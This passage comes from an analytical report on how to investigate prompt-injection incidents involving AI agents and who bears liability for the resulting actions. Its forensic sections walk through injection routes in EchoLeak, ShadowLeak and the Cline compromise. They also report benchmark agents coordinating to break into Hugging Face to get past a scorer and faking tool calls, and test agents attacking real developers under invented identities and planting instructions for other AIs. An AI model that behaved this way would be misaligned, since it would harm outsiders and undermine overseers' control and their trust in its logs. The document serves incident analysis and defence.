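5. Test the rival explanations. The employee may have ordered the payment, the model may have overreached, the set-up may have been faulty, or another agent may have asked for it.

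A copy of the chat window is not enough for step 1. In the OpenClaw case, the window probably still showed the user's instruction even though the model no longer had it.

The record may also contain the injection itself, so an investigator who asks an AI tool to summarise the log exposes the tool to the same text. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) examines this danger. It describes a workflow in which investigators first preserve the original and compute its hash, a short fingerprint that would reveal any later change, and the model works on a copy. An injection can at worst lead a read-only tool to a wrong conclusion, but it could do further damage through a tool that can also delete files or use the network.

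When the context is very long, software can suggest where to look in step 2. *AttnTrace* (2025) describes a method for tracing an action back to the texts that induced it. In one test, the researchers planted three malicious texts in a healthcare agent's memory and had the agent retrieve 50 entries. Such a method can only list candidates, because a text can also influence an action legitimately.

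Many firms will not have kept the records they need. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of log. A trajectory log lists what the agent observed and did, such as recalling a note about a supplier. A function-call log records what the program's code did underneath, which might include the file the note came from. Investigators usually have the trajectory log and the program's source code, but often little of the function-call log. Developers may not have foreseen which calls would matter, or may have switched off full logging because it slowed the program or raised privacy concerns.

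### What each explanation would leave in the record

| Explanation | What the record would contain | What replays would show | What is often missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's own instruction | A request or approval from the user's session that covers the payment | The payment continues without the suspicious wording | Proof that the user typed, clicked or read it |
| Outside text | A passage that a stranger could write, in which the payment first comes up | The payment stops without the passage, and stays away if only its facts return | The passage as the model received it; pages that someone has since edited or deleted |
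| The model's own overreach | No request for the payment before the model's own reasoning or tool call | The payment continues with a neutral version of the email | The full reasoning; the exact model version |
| A faulty set-up | Standing instructions, permissions or a badly written task that invite the payment | The payment stops once someone corrects the set-up | Earlier versions of the instructions and settings |
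| Another agent's message | A request that arrives from the other agent | The payment stops without the message | The other agent's log, which may lead on to a stranger |

A log entry that attributes an action to the user does not prove that the user took it. Constantin describes forged clicks that Claude for Chrome accepted as genuine, so a log kept by that extension would presumably have recorded them as the user's.

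Several of these explanations can be true at once. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) treats an incident as having a chain of causes, an idea it borrows from safety-critical industries. A stranger's email may have prompted the payment, but only because the firm had given a payment tool to an assistant that was summarising mail.

Some causes would also not show up in the firm's own records. The list in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) includes poisoned training data, the secret substitution of one model for another, and a null hypothesis, in which a model that works as designed does harm without any attack. An investigator with logs and access to some components can reconstruct an injection's path and replay the inputs. A regulator who can only query the finished system may be able to show that it behaves harmfully, but can't independently tell whether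 the cause lies in the model or in what it read.

### Invoice case 1

In case 1, the employee asked for a summary of the mail and the assistant paid an invoice. Suppose the firm's log contains these invented entries:

| Time | Entry | Who wrote the text |
|---|---|---|
| 09:02:10 | Standing instructions: help staff with mail and supplier payments | The firm's developer |
| 09:02:11 | Request to summarise today's mail | The employee |
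| 09:02:14 | Tool result with 14 emails. Email 9 contains an invoice for 4,800 euros and a claim that software must settle it before reporting on the mailbox | Someone able to send mail from the supplier's address |
| 09:02:21 | Tool call to pay 4,800 euros to the account given in email 9 | The assistant |
| 09:02:26 | Summary of 14 emails that does not mention the payment | The assistant |

The employee's request doesn't cover a payment. The assistant's memory holds nothing about this supplier, and the purchasing agent sent no messages that day. This payment first comes up in email 9. But the standing instructions do mention supplier payments, so a faulty set-up could still be the cause. The model may also have overreached, because a model that sees an unpaid invoice and has a payment tool might pay without any prompting.

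The investigator restores the context as it stood just before the payment and runs the step 20 times. The assistant pays in 17 runs. Without email 9, it pays in none of 20. That difference is far too large to be chance, but zero payments in 20 runs doesn't prove that the assistant would never pay without the email. The highest true rate $p$ that is still compatible with this result, at the one-sided 95% limit, satisfies

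$$(1-p)^{20} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.14.$$

The true rate could therefore be as high as about 14%. Bringing that limit down to 5% would take 59 runs without a payment, but 14% is low enough for this investigation. If the agent paid in 14% of runs without the email and 85% of runs with it, at least $1 - 0.14/0.85$, or about 84%, of the payments it made after reading the email would not have happened without it.

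A more serious weakness of the comparison is that deleting the email also deletes the invoice, so the result would look the same if the assistant paid every invoice it came across. The investigator therefore runs a third set of runs, similar to AttriGuard's replays, with the facts in email 9 left in but the claim about settling the invoice first removed. If the assistant now pays in one run out of 20, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 22%, the claim was the main cause. If it pays in 15 of the 20, the cause was more likely overreach or the standing instructions. Removing the words about supplier payments from those instructions would help to distinguish the two.

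The replays don't show who wrote the claim. Suppose the account number matches the supplier register, so the money went to a company the firm owed. Then a thief probably didn't write it, but anyone from an impatient clerk to the supplier's own AI agent could have. The firm would have to ask the supplier to find out.

### EchoLeak, an attack without a known victim

Investigators could carry out much more of this procedure for some published incidents than for others. EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is well documented as a possible attack route. Researchers at Aim Security showed that a single email could make Copilot retrieve unrelated company data and send it out in a web request, without any action by the user. They contacted Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finalised its fix that May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*.

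Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft reported no known exploitation against customers. EchoLeak shows that outside text could steer Copilot this way. A company that lost data in early 2025 would have good reason to test this explanation, but would need its own records to confirm it.

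Those records might not exist. The same paper describes ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, in which the attacker hid instructions in an email for the agent to find private data in the user's mailbox and send it to the attacker's address. The agent ran on OpenAI's servers, so the outgoing request might not appear in either the user's browser history or the employer's monitoring. Only OpenAI's logs would have contained it. OpenAI fixed this flaw in August 2025, and it also has no known victims.

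### Cline, an injection followed by outside harm

The strongest published case of an injection that harmed outsiders involves Cline, a programming agent. On 17 February 2026, someone released an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program that also installed OpenClaw on the user's computer. It remained the current version for about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) quotes an estimate of about 4,000 downloads, though some may have been repeats or made by automated systems.

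*Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) gives Cline's account of how this became possible. In December 2025, the company set up Claude to sort bug reports on GitHub, a site where developers share code. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and Claude could run commands in response. An attacker could use a report to make Claude run malicious code, then plant altered files in storage shared with the nightly release process, which held the credentials for publishing new versions.

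The security researcher Adnan Khan had found the flaw and reported it to Cline on 1 January, but he received no answer until he published it on 9 February. Cline then removed the bug-sorting agent within half an hour and began replacing its credentials, but it deleted the wrong one. The next day an anonymous person told Khan they had working credentials. Cline replied to Khan that it had revoked them all. The unauthorised release six days later used the credential Cline had missed.

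No published source includes a log of what Claude did, so outsiders have had to reconstruct it:

- Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, recovered a bug report from 28 January whose title told the agent to install software from the attacker's copy of the project. About five minutes after filing it, the account holder had closed the report and changed its title to "user error". The report later disappeared from GitHub, but a public archive had kept the original.
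- In *Clinejection* (2026), Khan reports that Claude Opus 4.5 ran a similar planted command in every attempt on his own copy of the project. Cline's agent used the same version of the model. He doesn't give the number of attempts.
- Khan also found unusual failures in Cline's nightly releases between 31 January and 3 February, of a kind that tampering with the shared storage would produce.

Khan wrote that it was unclear whether the intruder had come in through the bug-sorting agent, although this was the most obvious path. Bargury later published the recovered title, which makes that path considerably more likely. The outside harm and the attempted injection are well established. Claude very probably obeyed the injection, but only a log of its run could show whether it did.

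Attacks on Opus 4.5 had the lowest success rate in the public competition, at 0.5%, yet the model failed every time here. The software had inserted the title directly into Claude's instructions, so the attacker's words did not arrive as a tool result. The set-up was faulty both in doing this and in letting Claude run commands. A person, not Claude, published the altered version, using a stolen credential that Cline had failed to revoke.

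### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The published reports describe no outsider injecting instructions into the agents. OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, the flag, as proof. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to leave messages for each other in a shared software store, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

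OpenAI and Hugging Face each held part of the evidence. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI realised it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. An investigator should therefore compare the agent's log with the logs of anyone the agent may have affected.

#### The agents' motive

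In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had searched Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the benchmark. A month later, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded instead that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI systems, worked on the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research.

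The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, so they no longer needed to steal it. But they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not obtained the flag in the permitted way. They hoped to learn how to get around this check from records of other test runs at Hugging Face. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not switched the check on.

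The inference is fairly strong because both the order of events and the agents' words support it. An agent's explanation of itself is weak evidence, but here hundreds of agents were asking each other for help with the same problem when they already had the answers.

The record was still incomplete. The investigators estimate that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The rest was missing partly because some agents' computing environments had reset and wiped recent entries. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, an agent had faked tool calls, so the log showed one command while another ran. All the fakes they found were small, obvious tests, but subtler ones would have been harder to detect.

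There was also far too much material for three people to read, so they gave most of it to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the attackers. METR found that these assistants often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about, and one did not make clear that an agent's behaviour had been deceptive. METR says it could not rule out that the assistants lied.

The invoice firm can avoid part of this problem if the mail server and the payment tool keep their own logs where the assistant has no permission to change them.

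#### Several causes together

OpenAI had not told the agents to do any of this. Their instructions permitted them to exploit only the specified weakness, which counts against the explanation that they were following the user's orders. The evidence supports each of the three other explanations to some degree.

The set-up was faulty. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be broken in the specified way, and METR found that the agents that began looking for ways to cheat were usually those with impossible tasks. The software store didn't isolate its users from one another. OpenAI had also missed or failed to act on several earlier warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

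Messages from other agents also mattered. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received assignments that traced back to a single coordinating agent. METR says agents may have treated such requests as instructions, and one researcher noted that their training had included cooperation with other agents. No agent was a principal, so these messages were outside text, but tracing them leads only to other OpenAI agents.

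Finally, the agents overreached, since their reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task and joined in anyway. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes their actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. CyberScoop (2026) reports that OpenAI concluded the breach was as much a failure of alignment (the models didn't behave as intended) as of security.

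Working out how much each cause contributed would require rerunning the test on the same model with solvable tasks or without the message board. METR could not query the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated it. METR also left out how training had produced the behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months, but its team spent six days at OpenAI.

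### The British test runs

Later the same month, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a similar incident. Its agents had to solve a challenge on a simulated computer network, with access to the real internet and without the developers' usual filters against cyberattacks. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of them, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and used invented identities to press a volunteer to accept it. He refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

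In some runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond its task. Some agents with a correct prompt also went beyond their task, so the faulty set-up may have contributed to the incident but can't fully explain it. The comparison is rough, because AISI didn't plan it as an experiment and most of the actions came from one long line of activity.

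Agents also influenced each other across runs. One left public messages offering to collaborate, along with instructions for using accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. Someone reading only the log of a later run would have seen an agent using a stranger's account for no obvious reason.

It is harder to establish what the agent believed. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes reasoning in which the agent judged that GitHub was probably real, yet it apparently went on to treat the developers there as part of the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied this in simulated copies of the test. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking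 would harm real people. An investigator who relied on the logged reasoning could easily have mistaken an excuse for an honest error.

#### Replaying on a different model

Anthropic reran the incident from a particular point in the transcript. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. Someone who tested only one of those three might have concluded that the events before that point had little to do with the attack.

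The invoice firm would face the same difficulty if its provider updated the assistant's model before the investigation. If the new model doesn't pay after reading email 9, the old one may still have paid because of it. The provider may have trained the new model to resist such claims, or the new model may behave better because it recognises a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about which of these explains the better behaviour of newer models. If the new model does pay, that is some evidence that the email could steer the old one, but the old one may have paid at a quite different rate. The firm should therefore run its replays quickly and ask the provider how long the old version will be available.

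### Three meanings of intent

People who ask what was intended in such an incident may mean any of three things. The first is the injector's purpose, which is what the writer of the planted text hoped to achieve. The second is the user's purpose, which is what the user wanted from the task, even if the request expressed it poorly. The third is the goal that best explains what the agent did. An investigator infers this goal from the agent's behaviour, without having to assume that the agent wants things the way a person does.

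| Incident | Injector's purpose | User's purpose | Goal inferred from the agent's behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cline | Unknown; perhaps to demonstrate a flaw | To sort bug reports | Probably to sort the report, after a step that seemed necessary |
| Hugging Face | No known outside injector | To measure the models' hacking ability | To get past the scorer |
| AISI | No known outside injector | To measure the models' hacking ability | To solve the challenge, even at the expense of real people |

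Each needs its own evidence. Bargury infers that the person behind the Cline injection was probably looking for flaws to report, because the extra software was harmless and the account holder had earlier run tests on another company's project. That is plausible, but someone checking whether a stolen credential still worked might also have published something harmless. Whatever the person's motive, Cline wanted its agent to sort bug reports.

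An injector can also succeed without giving the agent a new goal. The title of the Cline report presented the installation as a step before sorting the report, so an agent that obeyed could still appear to be working for its user. In the two test incidents, by contrast, the agents pursued goals that no outsider had suggested and that their users would have rejected.

The injector may be another agent. During the AISI runs, a Mythos 5 agent planted instructions where it expected other AI systems to read them. If one of those systems had obeyed, an investigator looking for the injector's purpose would have ended up inferring it from the first agent's behaviour.

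In invoice case 1, the employee wanted a summary. The assistant's behaviour suggests that it paid to finish that summary, since email 9 described payment as a necessary step. The sender evidently expected software to read the email and wanted it to pay, but the log doesn't show whether he meant to get around the firm's approval or wrongly assumed that the firm paid invoices automatically. The firm can record that email 9 very probably caused the payment and that the employee did not order it, and leave the sender's purpose open until the supplier answers.

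## Who answers for a steered action

The firm now knows that email 9 very probably caused the payment, but that does not settle whether anyone has to repay the 4,800 euros. The party that caused a loss, the party that intended it and the party liable for it can all be different. An honest supplier may have caused the payment with a clumsy reminder. The bank carried out the payment, though nobody there intended it. The firm neither wrote the email nor wanted the payment, yet it may have to bear the loss because it gave the assistant access to its account.

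Most of the relevant rules are older than AI agents and differ between countries. The closest court decisions concern a shopping agent, a chatbot and a forged email. None involves prompt injection, so they apply to it only by analogy.

### The person who planted the text

In the UK, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to cause a computer to perform any function with intent to secure access to a program or data, if the person knows the access is unauthorised. Securing access includes making a program run. In case 1, a sender who wrote his email to set off the firm's payment tool would seem to fit this description, even though he never logged in. The intent need not concern any particular computer, so the offence could also cover text planted on a public web page for any agent that reads it. A clerk who wrongly believed that the firm paid invoices automatically would not know that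 the access was unauthorised.

Sending the false account number in case 2 is ordinary fraud. Under the UK's Fraud Act 2006, a person commits fraud by dishonestly making a false representation in order to gain or to cause a loss. The Act covers representations submitted to a system that responds to communications, even without human intervention, so it doesn't matter that only the assistant read the email. In Germany, ordinary fraud requires deceiving a person, so section 263a of the criminal code makes computer fraud a separate offence. In case 3, an honest sender has done nothing wrong, and the employee's careless instruction doesn't excuse a fraudster.

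### Amazon v. Perplexity

The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorisation and obtains information. When an agent uses its user's login, it is not obvious who accessed the computer. *Amazon v. Perplexity* produced the first federal appeals court ruling on agents that use online platforms on a user's behalf, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*.

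Perplexity makes Comet, a browser with an optional agent called the Assistant. When a user asks it to find something on Amazon, the Assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. In October 2025, Amazon demanded that Perplexity stop disguising Comet as Google's Chrome browser (*Demand to Cease and Desist*, 2025), and in November it sued. In March 2026, a district court in California temporarily barred the Assistant from Amazon's site. The court found strong evidence that Perplexity had entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's.

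The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted the ban on 4 August. Amazon had argued that the Assistant acts autonomously and that its actions belong to Perplexity, whose servers direct it. Perplexity had compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in an address at checkout. Judge Milan Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, held that "whoever" in the statute means a person and that the Assistant is a tool. Because Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's, the user was the one who accessed Amazon, with the Assistant's help. Smith added that courts must read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour, and that Amazon's reading might expose ordinary users to prosecution for helping Perplexity.

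The EFF, a digital rights group that had filed a brief in the case, welcomed the ruling, saying that users operate the tool. But the decision covers only "access" under the CFAA and its Californian equivalent, on the evidence then before the court. It leaves open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence, and whether a company might control an assistant so closely that the company itself gains access.

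Suppose an injection sends a user's agent into someone else's account. The access might count as the user's under Smith's reasoning, but the statute requires intentional access, and the user didn't intend it. The injector did, and a prosecutor could argue that he used the agent as his tool. His lawyer would reply that Perplexity also sent instructions to an agent, and the court held that Perplexity had not entered. That reply is weak because Perplexity's users had asked for the shopping, while only the injector asked for the intrusion. Still, the case would depend on how much control amounts to entry, which the court left undecided. If the injector was after money, a prosecutor might prefer to charge him with wire fraud.

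Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court left its ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what its own servers showed. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that a claim about the conduct of Perplexity's employees might be viable (Eslinger, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*, 2026). On 1 December, Eslinger reported that the judge had trimmed the amended suit but let the claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (*Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026). No court has finally decided whether Perplexity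 is liable.

Amazon now relies more on contract law. Smith had noted that the ruling leaves Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service. In September, Amazon blocked Muse, an assistant made by Meta, and customers who tried to shop with it saw a message saying that unauthorised agents violate conditions they had agreed to. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Ana Maria Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon had first asked Meta to remove the store from Muse and that Meta had declined. Customers who use such an agent may therefore breach their contract with Amazon even if the agent's developer has broken no hacking law.

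### An agent that is not an agent in law

In common-law countries, an agent can bind a principal to a contract if the principal has given the agent authority or has led others to believe the agent has it. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, not as an agent in this sense. A human agent who exceeds his authority may have to compensate the other side himself. The invoice assistant has no money and owes no legal duties, so any claim has to be against somebody behind it.

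Electronic-transaction laws partly address who is responsible for a program's actions. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every US state except New York has adopted, lets a program form a contract even if no human reviewed what it did. Its official commentary treats the program's acts as those of the person using it. The federal E-SIGN Act adds that the program's action must be "legally attributable" to the person to be bound, but doesn't explain when it is. Neither act has a rule for cases where a stranger steers the program.

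The Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the UN's trade law commission adopted in 2024, comes closer. It attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system. However, the other party may not rely on an action if that party knew or should have known that the user could not reasonably have expected it. A model law has no force until a country enacts it, but the rule would give sensible results. Choi and colleagues used a fake button in a review to make browser agents try to buy a product. If the seller had written that review, it could not hold the shopper to the purchase. If a stranger had written it, the seller would have had no reason to doubt the order, and the shopper would be bound unless she had a right to return the goods.

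Companies have not been able to blame the software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia tribunal rejected the argument that the airline's chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and held the airline liable for wrong information the chatbot had given a customer about refunds. No attacker had steered that chatbot, but a customer misled by a steered one could sue on the same basis.

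### Whether the bank has to refund the money

In the EU, the second Payment Services Directive requires a bank to refund a payment that its customer did not authorise. In case 1 the employee asked only for a summary, so the firm could argue that nobody consented to the payment. Under the directive, a record that valid credentials were used does not by itself prove consent, although a bank may exclude this rule in its contracts with businesses. The bank would answer that the firm consented in advance by giving the assistant standing access to the account, which is a strong argument if the assistant used its own credentials exactly as the firm had arranged.

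In case 2 the firm did consent to a payment. Under the same directive, a bank has carried out an order correctly if it pays the account number on the order, even if that number belongs to a thief. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area must also compare the payee's name with the account number and warn the customer of a mismatch before the customer authorises the transfer. A bank can be liable if it fails to do this, but not if it has given the warning. The firm should therefore make sure the warning stops the payment or reaches a person. If the assistant reads the warning and carries on, the firm will probably lose its best claim against the bank.

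American banks are better protected in business payments. Under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a bank that follows an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith can usually treat an order as the customer's, even if the customer never authorised it. The customer can avoid liability by proving that the order did not come through its own staff or systems, but this is hard to prove when the order came from an assistant the customer runs.

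In the UK, banks must reimburse consumers and very small businesses for most domestic transfers that a fraudster has tricked them into making, up to £85,000. The rules are written for cases where the fraudster deceived the customer, and it is untested whether they also apply when the fraudster deceived the customer's software.

### Negligence and defective products

If the thief cannot be found and the bank owes nothing, the firm may look for someone who was careless. American courts have dealt with a version of case 2 in which a person was deceived. In *Beau Townsend Ford v. Don Hinds Ford* (2018), a hacker used a car dealer's email account to send false payment details, and the buyer transferred more than $700,000 to him. The Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, sent the case back for a trial on whether either dealer's lack of care had contributed to the loss. In a similar dispute,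 the firm would blame the supplier for protecting its mailbox poorly, and the supplier would blame the firm for letting its assistant pay a new account without anyone calling to check.

A negligence claim against the model's developer is harder. English and American courts often reject such claims for purely financial losses and leave the parties to their contract, and software contracts usually limit the vendor's liability. The firm would also have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care, which is hard when attackers can still steer even the most resistant models. Under AB 316, a 2025 California law, anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They may still argue that someone else was at fault, which is usually true in an injection.

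The EU's new Product Liability Directive won't help the firm recover the 4,800 euros, because only individuals can claim under it, and only for injury, damaged property or lost data outside professional use. It might help someone whose assistant a stranger has steered into deleting family photographs. The directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Claimants must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not fault. The manufacturer remains fully liable even if a third party's act contributed to the damage, for instance by exploiting a security weakness.

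Site operators have strong protection from liability for what their users post. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally prevents courts from treating a site as the publisher of what its users write. The EU's Digital Services Act exempts hosts from liability unless they know of illegal content and fail to remove it.

For the three invoices, the likely positions are as follows, though courts have yet to test most of them:

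| Party | Case 1: summary requested, invoice paid | Case 2: false account number | Case 3: "do whatever the email asks" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer of the email | Commits an offence only if he knew he had no right to set off the payment | Commits fraud | Commits fraud only if the invoice is false |
| Employee | Did not order the payment | Ordered a payment to the supplier | Ordered the ordinary payment |
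| Firm | Can reclaim money it did not owe, if it finds the recipient | Bears the loss first and probably still owes the supplier | Bears the loss if the invoice is false |
| Model developer | Answers mainly under its contract | Same | Same |
| Mail or tool provider | Answers only for its own faults | Same | Same |
| Bank | Might owe a refund if the firm never consented | Owes nothing if it checked the name and gave any warning | Owes nothing for an order the firm authorised |

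### Who should bear the loss

Existing law puts the firm first in most rows, but that doesn't show the firm should come first. In June 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, set out the industry's position that agent security is a shared responsibility. The Forum says developers should anticipate how others will deploy their models and keep working on defences against injection. Deployers should restrict permissions, watch for unusual behaviour and, where appropriate, keep audit logs. Users decide how much access to grant, and more access increases the potential damage.

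The brief divides up security work but does not say who bears the loss when that work fails. The division is also uneven. The brief describes tool providers but gives them no task, and its only statement about merchants and host sites is that they may be able to detect an agent's scope of authority. *Secure by Design*, guidance issued in 2023 by the American cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners, would put more responsibility on software makers, because it tells them to take ownership of their customers' security outcomes. The guidance predates the brief and doesn't discuss agents, but under its principle a developer can't meet its duty by telling customers to be careful.

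The argument for holding deployers responsible is that they choose the agent's permissions. In case 2, the invoice firm can use its supplier register to stop the theft, whichever model it uses, and Cline could have denied its bug-sorting agent the ability to run commands. The model's developer can't know which suppliers a firm has or what a wrong payment would cost.

Only developers can train the model, and their results differ by a factor of ten between Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in Anthropic's benchmark. A developer that never pays for losses from injections has less reason to close such a gap. But if developers had to cover every loss, prices would rise, and cautious customers would pay for those who connect an agent to a bank account without any limits.

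The case for holding users responsible is the weakest. They know best what they meant to delegate, but they often can't see the text that steered the agent. The Forum also warns that approval screens may create only an illusion of oversight if users click through them.

A reasonable default is to place the loss on whoever set the agent's permissions, because that party can prevent the worst outcomes with fixed limits even if the model is fooled. That is the firm in the case of the invoice assistant, and usually the developer in the case of a consumer browser agent, since the company that trained the model also decided what the browser could do. A deployer should be able to recover the loss from the developer if the developer misstated how well the model resists injection or sold a product whose permissions the customer couldn't restrict. The user should bear the loss only if they approved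 the actual payment with the relevant facts on the screen.

### Agent identity and signed delegation

Such rules require evidence of who was acting and what the user had permitted, but a website now may not even know that an agent is visiting. Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and to keep to the public parts of the site, according to *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), by the law firm Cooley. The usual way to identify an agent is a user-agent string, a line of text that normally gives the browser's name, but any program can send any string. The Forum lists identity among its open problems because existing login systems assume predictable software and a single authenticated principal.

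Stronger proposals use digital signatures. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, has the agent sign its requests so that a shop can recognise it. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, from September 2025, also has the user sign a "mandate", which may state in advance what the agent can buy and at what price. If the user signs a mandate $m$ with a private key, producing the signature $\sigma$, anyone with the matching public key $pk$ can check that

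$$\text{Verify}(pk, m, \sigma) = 1.$$

A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed the mandate and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't prove that the user read or understood the mandate, or show why the agent made a particular payment. If the agent holds the key, an injection might cause it to sign, and the signature would then prove little more than a login does.

In case 1, signed delegation would help considerably. The employee would have signed a mandate only for reading mail, so a bank that required a mandate for each payment could refuse the transfer. In case 2, the employee would have signed a mandate to pay the invoices that are due, and a payment to the thief's account would pass the check. To prevent this, the mandate would have to include the list of permitted accounts, and even then a false entry in the register would carry a valid signature. In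 case 3, a signed order to do whatever the email asks would be good evidence that the employee gave it. This would make it harder for the firm to claim a refund, but a court would still have to decide whether the order covered a request for the payroll.

Identification also gives sites power over agents. Amazon wanted Comet to identify itself, which would have let Amazon block it. A shop could use the same signal to block agents that compare its prices with competitors' prices, even if nobody has steered them.
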